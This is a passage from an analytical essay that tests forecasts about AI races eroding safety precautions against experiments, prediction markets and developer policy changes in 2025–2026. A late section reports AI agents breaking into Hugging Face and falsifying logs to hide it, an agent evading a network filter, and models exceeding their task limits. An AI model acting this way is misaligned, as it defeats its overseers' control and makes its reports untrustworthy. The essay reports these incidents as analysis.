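The rules of the game may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. If two players are both safe for nine rounds, they split the prize and get 59 units each. If one of them is unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 6.7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. The expected payoff is then about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. A tiny cut in safety decides the race, as in the 2013 model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this was unrealistic.

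Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players, from the second round onward. The clearest was that players tended to be unsafe after their opponent had been unsafe. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high as after the opponent had been safe. This fits the fear in many of the forecasts that one careless competitor makes others careless too.

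Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the beginning, in which case each player's unsafe choices would tend to follow the other's even if neither was reacting. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for such differences between pairs. In that analysis, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

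The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, although the paper is named after it. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows what the published estimates imply for a player one step further ahead.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both players were safe | 26% lower |
| Only the opponent was unsafe | 8% lower |
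| Only the player was unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both players were unsafe | 23% higher |

So players who were ahead were more cautious only if they had been safe in the previous round. After an unsafe choice, they were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han report a significance test for the first row, and the result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048). It is not significant in a similar analysis that leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues show that, in theory, a laggard could plausibly be tempted to gamble, but this experiment adds only a little support for that idea.

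Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. When researchers try many comparisons, some will look convincing by chance, so a new experiment would need to test both patterns. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their results show associations, not the effect of one round's choice on the next. For example, a player's position depends on earlier choices, because unsafe development is faster.

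The researchers also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 10%, the best strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the opponent. The model reproduces the overall differences between the groups, but they chose its strategies after seeing how people had played, so the fit is not an independent test.

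The experiment's biggest weakness as a test of the forecasts is that it had no group that developed the technology alone, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Players might have been unsafe without a rival too, since an unsafe choice earned more in every round.

The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the forecasts, an AI disaster would harm everyone, including people who had no part in the race. Real companies might be less careful than these players if others would bear most of the damage, or more careful because they have reputations to protect and regulators and staff who can object. The players were also ordinary volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, who played only a few rounds of a game about an imaginary technology.

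Older experiments on contests do vary the competition itself. In their review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han write that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes a larger share of the rewards. The results also depend on details such as the rules of the contest and whether people have won or lost before. This supports the general idea that competition can make people take risks. But few of these experiments involve what the forecasters had in mind, a repeated race in which each risky step brings a player closer to both the prize and a disaster.

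## How specific and testable the forecasts were

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman made one of the more specific predictions from before 2025, that a race to superintelligence would shift resources from control research to capabilities research. Still, to check it, someone would have to decide whose resources count and when the race began, find out how those resources were divided beforehand, and set a date by which the shift should have happened.

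### Seven requirements

A forecast that competition will erode precautions is fully testable if it has seven parts:

- An actor, such as a named company or government.
- A condition, such as a lead of less than three months, unless the forecast applies whatever happens.
- A precaution that outsiders can observe, such as the number of weeks a developer spends on safety tests.
- A baseline, which is the level of that precaution before the change or without the race.
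- A date. Without one, the forecaster can always reply that the change hasn't happened yet.
- A probability.
- A cause. If a company shortens its tests because it has run out of money, that shouldn't count as a success for a forecast about competition.

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure accuracy. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast that something "might" happen can't be scored because it gives no numerical probability.

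The next table marks ten claims against these requirements. A bare "no" means that the claim includes nothing of the kind.

| Claim | Actor | Condition | Precaution | Baseline | Date | Probability | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2009, reporting other people's view: regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete | Partly: unnamed jurisdictions | Partly: some of them regulate | Partly: rules that slow the field | No | No | No | Yes: competition between jurisdictions |
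| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013: more enmity, and usually more teams, mean more danger | No: any team | Partly: exact but unmeasured | No: an abstract safety level | Partly: a team without rivals | No | Partly: needs values for *n*, *e* and µ | Yes: skimping on safety adds speed |
| Bostrom, 2014: competing teams can't share what they learn about control | No: any team | Partly: teams compete | Yes: sharing safety research | No | No | No | Yes: secrecy |
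| OpenAI Charter, 2018: a race could leave no time for adequate precautions | Partly: AGI developers | Partly: an undefined race | No: "adequate" is undefined | No | No | No: a worry only | Yes: lack of time |
| Scharre, 2019: countries that believe in a race will rush unsafe systems into use | Partly: unnamed countries | Partly: beliefs are hard to observe | Partly: testing before use | No | No | No | Yes: fear of falling behind |
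| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023: rival armed forces will leave decisions to AI | Partly: unnamed armed forces | Partly: adversaries automate | Yes: human control of retaliation | Partly: people decide now | No | No: the 10% and 99% are hypothetical | Yes: AI reacts faster than people |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: with a two-month lead, the US would race without restraint | Yes: the US | Yes: two months | Partly: a delay for safety work | Partly: a two-year lead | Partly: around 2028 or 2029 | Partly: "almost certainly" | Yes: fear of China |
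| Aschenbrenner, 2024: a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Yes: the US government | Not needed | No: not about precautions | Yes: no project in 2024 | Yes: end of 2028 at the latest | No | Partly: alarm in Washington |
| Tegmark, 2024: Amodei's strategy would make both sides cut corners | Yes: the West and China | Partly: no test for adopting the strategy | No: unspecified corners | No | No | Partly: "virtually guarantees" | Yes: each side hurries |
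| Katzke and Futerman, 2024: a race would move resources away from control research | Yes: the US and China | Partly: no test for when a race begins | Yes: share of resources | No | No | No | Yes: each side wants to win |

Another reader might change some of these marks, but probably not the pattern across the columns. The forecasters explained well why precautions would erode, but only Aschenbrenner gave dates, and nobody gave a numerical probability for the real world. The OpenAI Charter mentions a better-than-even chance, but in its promise to help a rival, not in its stated concern about a race.

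Aschenbrenner's claim about a two-month lead comes closest to meeting the requirements, since it satisfies each one at least in part. Its precision doesn't make it more likely to be true, but it does make it easier to refute, so we learn more if it turns out to be right.

### Directions, conditions and dates

The claim that more rivals mean more risk predicts the direction of an effect. To test it, we would need to compare many races that differ in the number of rivals but are otherwise similar, and the history of AI provides only one race. The number of leading laboratories has changed over time, but so have the technology, funding and law. Armstrong and colleagues also allow for exceptions, so even a clear case in which more rivals brought less danger wouldn't refute their model.

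Tegmark's claim is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what follows if a stated condition holds. If the West never pursues Amodei's strategy, nobody will find out whether Tegmark was right. Conditional forecasts are also easy to defend after the fact. If the United States turned out to be six months ahead, for example, Aschenbrenner could explain continued caution by saying the lead was long enough, or carelessness by saying it was too short.

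Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project has a date, but the date is loose and the period has not ended. "By 27/28" could mean the end of 2027 or the end of 2028, and elsewhere in *Situational Awareness* he expected the project to be under way "by late 26/27/28". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), in which a blogger scored his predictions, therefore called the verdict on the political ones provisional. It also judged his remark that "we'll all be in a bunker" correct in spirit and wrong in form, but almost any forecast can get partial credit like this if no scoring rule is agreed beforehand.

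Aschenbrenner also forecast a government project, which he wanted partly because he thought it would be more careful than private companies. If the project begins on time, that forecast will have come true, but its start will be little evidence about safety precautions either way.

### Turning a warning into a question

Someone in December 2024 might have wanted to test the claim that a close race will force developers to drop caution. *Situational Awareness* makes nearly that claim when it describes rivals in a tight race as "forced to throw any caution by the wayside".

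Safety frameworks are convenient evidence of how cautious companies are, because companies publish dated versions that anyone can compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a changelog going back to September 2023 and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, offers a simple baseline. Before April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The vague claim can now become a question:

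*Suppose that on 1 January 2025 another company's best model is no more than six months behind OpenAI's on a specified public index. Will OpenAI publish, by 31 December 2026, a version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it release a model above "medium" risk because a competitor has released a similar one?*

The resolution rule might be that the answer is yes if the published text contains such a permission, even if OpenAI never uses it. Interviews, leaks and press reports wouldn't count. If OpenAI renamed its risk levels, three judges chosen beforehand would decide by majority whether the new level was above the old "medium". If no rival was within six months, the question would be void.

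Each part of the original claim now has a definite meaning:

| Original words | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A close race | A rival within six months on one index |
| Will | By 31 December 2026, with a probability from each forecaster |
| Force | The text gives a competitor's release as the reason |
| Developers | OpenAI |
| Drop caution | Permit a release that the old rule prohibited |

The new version of the forecast leaves out much of what worried the forecasters. The answer would be no if OpenAI kept the rule but spent two days on tests that used to take two months. It would also be no if OpenAI scrapped the whole framework without giving a reason, although most people would consider that a bigger loss of caution than adding the permission. Adding the permission would make the answer yes, even if OpenAI never used it. The scorer would also have to check that both versions of the framework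 measure risk at the same point, either before or after OpenAI adds its safeguards.

The question is also about one company in ordinary competition, whereas Aschenbrenner was thinking of two countries during an intelligence explosion. Either answer would therefore be only weak evidence about his forecast.

"Force" loses the most meaning when the forecast is turned into a yes-or-no question, because a company's written reason may not be its real one, and a single case can't show what the company would have done without rivals. Suppose the chance of a yes is 60% if competition erodes precautions, and 40% if companies relax their rules anyway as they gain experience and mention rivals because it sounds better. Someone who at first found both explanations equally likely, and waited two years for a yes, should raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 60%.

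Anyone who writes such a question today also has the benefit of hindsight, because Fortune reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update included a permission of roughly this kind. A question written with that knowledge can illustrate the method but can't demonstrate foresight. A fairer test would cover every developer that had a safety framework at the end of 2024.

### Probabilities from before 2025

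Some people turned parts of the debate into questions with probabilities. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and on Manifold, another site, people bet, mostly with play money. The table gives figures from before 2025. The Manifold figures on pauses and cooperation have no exact date but appear to come from late 2024.

| Question | Website | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When, if ever, will a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project to build AGI begin? | Metaculus | 30 December 2024 | Median of May 2028 |
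| Will Aschenbrenner's government project exist before 2029? | Manifold | 16 December 2024 | 40% |
| Will a government project build the first AGI? | Metaculus | 30 October 2024 | 10% |
| Will a nationalised organisation build the first AGI? | Metaculus | 31 December 2024 | 12% |
| Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announce a safety pause in large training runs before 2026? | Metaculus | 20 October 2024 | 5% |
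| The same question | Manifold | Late 2024 | 12% |
| Will OpenAI voluntarily pause capabilities research before 2027? | Manifold | Late 2024 | 16% |
| Will OpenAI announce cooperation with rivals to ease the race by 2027? | Manifold | Late 2024 | 62% |

Metaculus forecasters took a national AGI project seriously but were very unsure when it might start. On the question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2025 to December 2038, with an 18.5% chance that no project would begin before 2050. Only 71 people had taken part. The user Anthony (2020) opened the question four years before Aschenbrenner's essay, so the idea didn't start with Aschenbrenner. By July 2026, the median forecast was February 2028, three months earlier than at the end of 2024.

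A median start date of 2028 for a government project is compatible with a 10% chance that a government builds the first AGI, because a private company could still finish first. The 12% for a nationalised organisation is harder to reconcile with that 10%. Nationalising a company would presumably create a government project, so nationalisation should not get the higher probability. The difference is small, though, and the two questions attracted different groups of forecasters.

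Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* resolves yes only if a project mainly concerned with national security has at least 200 researchers in a secure location and a trillion dollars is spent on computing before the market closes. One trader objected that the conditions were very demanding. The market could still resolve no if Aschenbrenner were right about the project, for example if the government had spent only $300 billion. Another commenter pointed out that such projects tend to be secret, so people would dispute a no. The price was 35% at the end of January 2025.

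Other questions use much lower thresholds. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* requires either $10 billion for a single project or the nationalisation of a laboratory worth that much. Traders in a Manifold market about funding from Congress discussed whether a $100 million defence contract would count, or whether it would take $50 billion to $100 billion. The amounts considered for a "Manhattan Project" therefore differ by a factor of 10,000, from that $100 million contract to the trillion-dollar rule.

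The US-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative in November 2024. A reader of the forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) asked how often such recommendations are carried out, which would have been a sensible starting point for estimating the probability that this one would be. Nobody in the thread answered, though someone mentioned a Manifold market with little trading.

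IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports a more careful estimate from a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy. They gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build a certain kind of advanced AI, assuming it was first built in the United States and by 2035. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The workshop may not have taken place before 2025, so the figure doesn't belong in the table.

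No probability estimate from before 2025 turned up on Metaculus or Manifold for whether a named developer would weaken its safety framework. The closest questions are about pauses, but they don't isolate the effect of competition. Someone could expect no pause because competition is too fierce, or because the models aren't dangerous enough to need one. The Manifold market on large training runs counts a pause of any length, but only if the company announces it.

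One market concerned a specific safety framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had predicted a substantial chance that its commitments would force the company to pause at some point. The critic Oliver Habryka then set up a Manifold market on whether the policy's security commitments would lead to a pause of at least a month, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Traders immediately disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One thought the policy required nothing until the company had developed the more dangerous models. A commenter put the chance at about 5% for a stricter version, in which Anthropic would pause long enough to solve the problems.

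Two people who disagree about a forecast should turn it into a question by finding an event that would settle their disagreement. A pause by Anthropic would have shown that its commitments worked, but the absence of one could mean that the company met them, changed them or never reached the point where they applied.

### Four obstacles to scoring

Precautions can increase and still fall further behind the danger. Suppose a developer tested its models for 10 weeks in 2024 and 15 weeks in 2026, but adequate tests would have taken 12 weeks and then 40. Testing grew by half, but fell from 83% to 38% of what was needed. Both a critic and a defender could cite these numbers, and judging between them would require knowing how dangerous the models are, which developers themselves often don't know. In a passage that a reader of Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most quick tests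 of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

It can be unclear even whether a change strengthened or weakened precautions. When Anthropic replaced its RSP in 2026, it dropped its promise to pause and introduced public risk reports. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, called the new policy a substantial improvement, while Mowshowitz thought the company had broken important promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), valued the reports for their transparency but noted that they still relied largely on what the company said about itself. Anyone scoring a forecast that said only that precautions would become "weaker" would have to judge whether the reports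 made up for the lost promise.

A warning can make its own forecast look wrong by prompting people to act. Suppose there is a 70% chance that precautions will erode, but the warning persuades a government to regulate and the chance falls to 20%. If precautions then hold, the forecaster scores poorly even though the warning helped. GovAI worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they don't, they may never have meant to, or GovAI's warning may have deterred them. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating what they expect if nobody acts on the warning. Otherwise, anyone whose forecast fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. That claim is credible only if someone with the power to act changed a decision and gave the warning as a reason.

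Talk of a race can help a forecast come true. If Washington starts an AGI project in 2027 and the officials in charge say that *Situational Awareness* convinced them, Aschenbrenner will have predicted the project correctly, and Futerman will have been right that the prediction would make it more likely. They disagree about whether the project would have happened anyway, and its existence can't settle that. The order of events might help, because the talk is less likely to be the cause if China began a large effort before American politicians started to talk about one. Companies can encourage each other in a similar way. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's reasoning about competitors to make others less willing to accept the disadvantages of caution.

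Finally, a company that cuts its precautions to save money, or because its staff find them tedious, has an obvious reason to blame its rivals instead. Anthropic's 2026 change shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Attack of the Fanboy, a news site, he also denied that the company had given in to market incentives. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thought that specific commitments had been a mistake in the first place. Both reasons could be sincere and could have contributed to the change.

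Karnofsky (2026) points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The second version of its policy said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Because Anthropic named competition as a possible reason long before it needed one, competition is less likely to have been purely a pretext, though a company can also prepare an excuse in advance.

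One way to test whether competition erodes safety precautions is to check whether companies become more careful when it eases. If a developer blames its rivals for its weak precautions while it is behind, but is no more careful after gaining a long lead, competition was probably not the main cause.

### Do warnings need to be testable?

Many of these writers could fairly object that they never set out to make forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues hoped their model would be useful for "planning and regulating" new technologies, and Askell and colleagues explicitly declined to make predictions. Their warnings about the risk could be sound even if the harm never occurred.

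This is a good defence when precautions are cheap. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government confident that it would do so doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 50%, or in which year the disaster would happen.

The defence is weaker when the advice is expensive to follow or could backfire. Merging the American laboratories might reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it might also provoke China into racing harder, so a government needs to know which effect is larger. A regulator can't follow the 2013 model's advice on secrecy without values for enmity and µ, which a testable forecast would also need.

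Nobody has records of past races to build superintelligence, whereas a fire inspector who warns about blocked exits can cite fires in which they killed people. Policymakers would therefore have to rely on the forecasters' reasoning alone, which makes it more important to check the parts of the forecasts that can be checked early, such as how companies treat their published commitments.

People who decline to have their forecasts scored also can't claim credit for them later. After Anthropic changed its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that events had again justified his cynicism and that others should take note. A reader of Mowshowitz looked for an earlier statement by Yudkowsky that the policy was empty, found none, and described his claim as "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction". Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had made several such predictions at a conference in 2024, in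 front of more than 30 people. That reader may well be right, but without a written record nobody can check Yudkowsky's exact words, how confident he was, or what else he predicted that day.

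## The forecasts compared with events of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to weaken some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, mainly because other developers might not pause too. These two decisions come closest to what the forecasters feared. But in the summer of 2026 both companies halted some of their work for safety reasons, and in September the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about the dangers of AI.

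### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers models that could help cause severe harm. The announcement defines two levels of capability. "High" models could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and "Critical" models could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

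The framework lets OpenAI lower these safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The stated purpose of the last condition is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

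The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can use a rival's model to learn how to break into a power station, OpenAI prevents few attacks by making its own model refuse. But small increases in risk add up. Suppose the first careless release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%, and four other companies then make releases that each add half a percentage point. Each of the four could say that it had barely changed the risk, but together they would have raised it from 5% to 7%.

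In the 2013 model, teams undercut each other's precautions in small steps. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule couldn't do that, because neither could go below the other. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their precautions almost to its own level, if they judged that doing so would hardly change the overall risk.

Fortune reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision, in the same update, to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of a severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. It didn't mention rivals. If that explanation is sincere, OpenAI loosened only one of the two rules because of competition.

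The clause changed what OpenAI may do, but this does not mean that OpenAI has acted differently. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and the changes it announced in August 2026 made its safeguards stricter.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

GovAI explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment.

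Anthropic's main reason was a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to what its rivals might do. This still fits the forecasts, which expected developers to cut precautions because others had done so or might.

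Anthropic (2026) explained more fully in its announcement that its tests were too inconclusive to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had found that its highest security standard, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, was "currently not possible".

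Competition can't be the whole explanation, because a company without rivals would also face unclear tests and unattainable security. But it could wait for both to improve without the risk of falling behind.

The new policy lists Anthropic's own commitments alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, which include precautions that Anthropic won't promise to take alone. For example, if an AI could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19, the policy recommends that its developer be able to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse it. That would probably require RAND's second-highest level of security. Anthropic itself promises at least to keep its existing protections, apply them to more kinds of misuse, and research the most worrying threats.

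An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors, but it doesn't cover the case in the fourth row of the table.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
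| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race against a competitor with weak or unknown safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The first commitment resembles Aschenbrenner's idea that a leader can use part of its lead for safety. The second resembles restraint in the trust dilemma of *The Manhattan Trap*. The commitments don't cover the case that worried almost all the forecasters. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic didn't say how many months make a lead significant. It kept the appendix in the July 2026 version.

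The February change weakened a promise about future models but left existing protections in place. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost, and now promised to maintain or improve them. Its new public risk reports are due every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances.

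An earlier, less noticed change did affect current protections. In May 2025, the same month it introduced the stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required the company to defend against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Aschenbrenner had predicted that competition would weaken security against spies, and the change went in that direction. But Anthropic's stated reason was that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk, and it didn't mention rivals.

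Anthropic also reviewed its hope for a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy in 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. This is evidence that competitors can raise each other's standards, though it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in saying so. The standards that spread were mostly ones a company could meet while still competing. Anthropic had also hoped that governments and other companies would act together once models became more dangerous, and it acknowledged that this had largely not happened.

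### Foreign or domestic rivals?

A weakened policy does not show whether foreign or domestic rivals caused the change. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both refer to other developers in general, so a release by an American company would trigger OpenAI's clause just as a Chinese one would. The two pressures are also hard to separate. If the US government leaves American companies unregulated because it fears China, those companies are freer to weaken precautions to compete with each other, and a company that relaxes its rules to keep up with an American competitor is then responding to both pressures. Separating them would require a period in which only one changed, for instance if a strict American safety law took effect while Chinese companies kept advancing as before.

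### Pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

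OpenAI responded in August by tightening its controls on network access and on what its research systems may do, and by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also made the changes because it had found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

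OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework when it announced that Astra might have reached that level. This is a modest sign that precautions were falling behind capabilities, even though the precautions were getting stricter.

The pause was also shorter than the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had imagined a leader making. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later.

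Other halts followed in quick succession:

- **Anthropic, August:** The company stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.
- **OpenAI, September:** The company paused training and other work on its most capable models that involved the use of tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this to an agent that evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.
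- **OpenAI, late September:** The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions contradict the simplest version of the forecasts, in which competition keeps every developer from stopping. They are weaker evidence against the more careful versions. The first three pauses came after AI systems had escaped their limits, whereas the forecasters wanted developers to take precautions before anything went wrong. A company whose software has broken into someone else's computers may stop to avoid lawsuits or angry customers, whatever it thinks about long-term risks. The shelved release is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests and gave up a planned product.

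We can't tell from the incidents alone whether competition had made the companies careless, because a developer without rivals can also configure a test badly. To attribute the incidents to the race, we would need evidence that staff had skipped a check or shortened a review to keep up with a rival.

In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) summarises its three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Only the other two proposals would require a company to slow down, and they depend on rivals agreeing.

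The summer's events also bear on Bostrom's prediction that competing teams could not share what they learn about controlling AI. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published reports on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's competitors can read them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards. Bostrom's worry may still apply to findings that companies keep to themselves, which outsiders can't count.

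### An official race without a Manhattan Project

The Trump administration described AI development as a race, but by November 2026 it had not set up the kind of project that Aschenbrenner predicted and the US-China Commission recommended. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance in AI". The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster infrastructure construction, pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense.

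The Commission wanted a programme to acquire AGI, whereas the plan aims to get as many people as possible to use American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Officials who think this have little reason to move hundreds of researchers to a secure site.

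The Genesis Mission comes closer, at least in rhetoric. Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the order instructed the Department of Energy to build a computing platform that uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research. It did not merge the AI companies or make AGI the goal.

In September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord with six technology companies, which agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the companies remain separate competitors. In October, Trump named an official to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which might grow into something larger.

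The attack on Hugging Face was less serious than the incidents that Aschenbrenner thought might alarm Washington, but prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter rules in the following weeks. So far the alarm has led to a voluntary accord and diplomacy, not the government takeover of the research that he predicted would happen by the end of 2028.

#### China's plans

The newer evidence on China supports Lovely's 2024 doubts. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China made a cautious commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also had not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a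 state project on the scale of Silicon Valley's plans would probably require.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but they spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence". However, two of the three had already argued in 2025 against racing, so their view isn't new, and public plans would not reveal a secret programme.

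#### China as a reason not to regulate

Fear of China had a clearer effect on regulation than on research. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Sacks defended the decision by pointing to a strong new model from DeepSeek, and said that Biden's order had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". DeepSeek released the model on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model can't have been the original reason for the decision.

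Companies used the same argument. OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal. A political fund launched in 2025 by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer also retells a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided that the claim was only a sales pitch.

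These examples give some support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race can do harm even if there is no race. Companies and officials cited a race when they argued against regulation, and Anthropic then named the lack of government action among its reasons for giving up its promise to pause. It is uncertain whether talk of a race was needed to defeat regulation, because the same companies might have succeeded with other arguments, such as the cost of compliance.

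Transformer is not neutral in this debate. Its article draws on a paper that the article's author and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Transformer's main funder has also supported some of the organisations that shaped American policy on China. But the Action Plan's opening and OpenAI's advice are public, so anyone can check them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Futerman expected much cooperation between governments that saw AI as a race. In 2026, the two governments started to talk even though they called themselves competitors.

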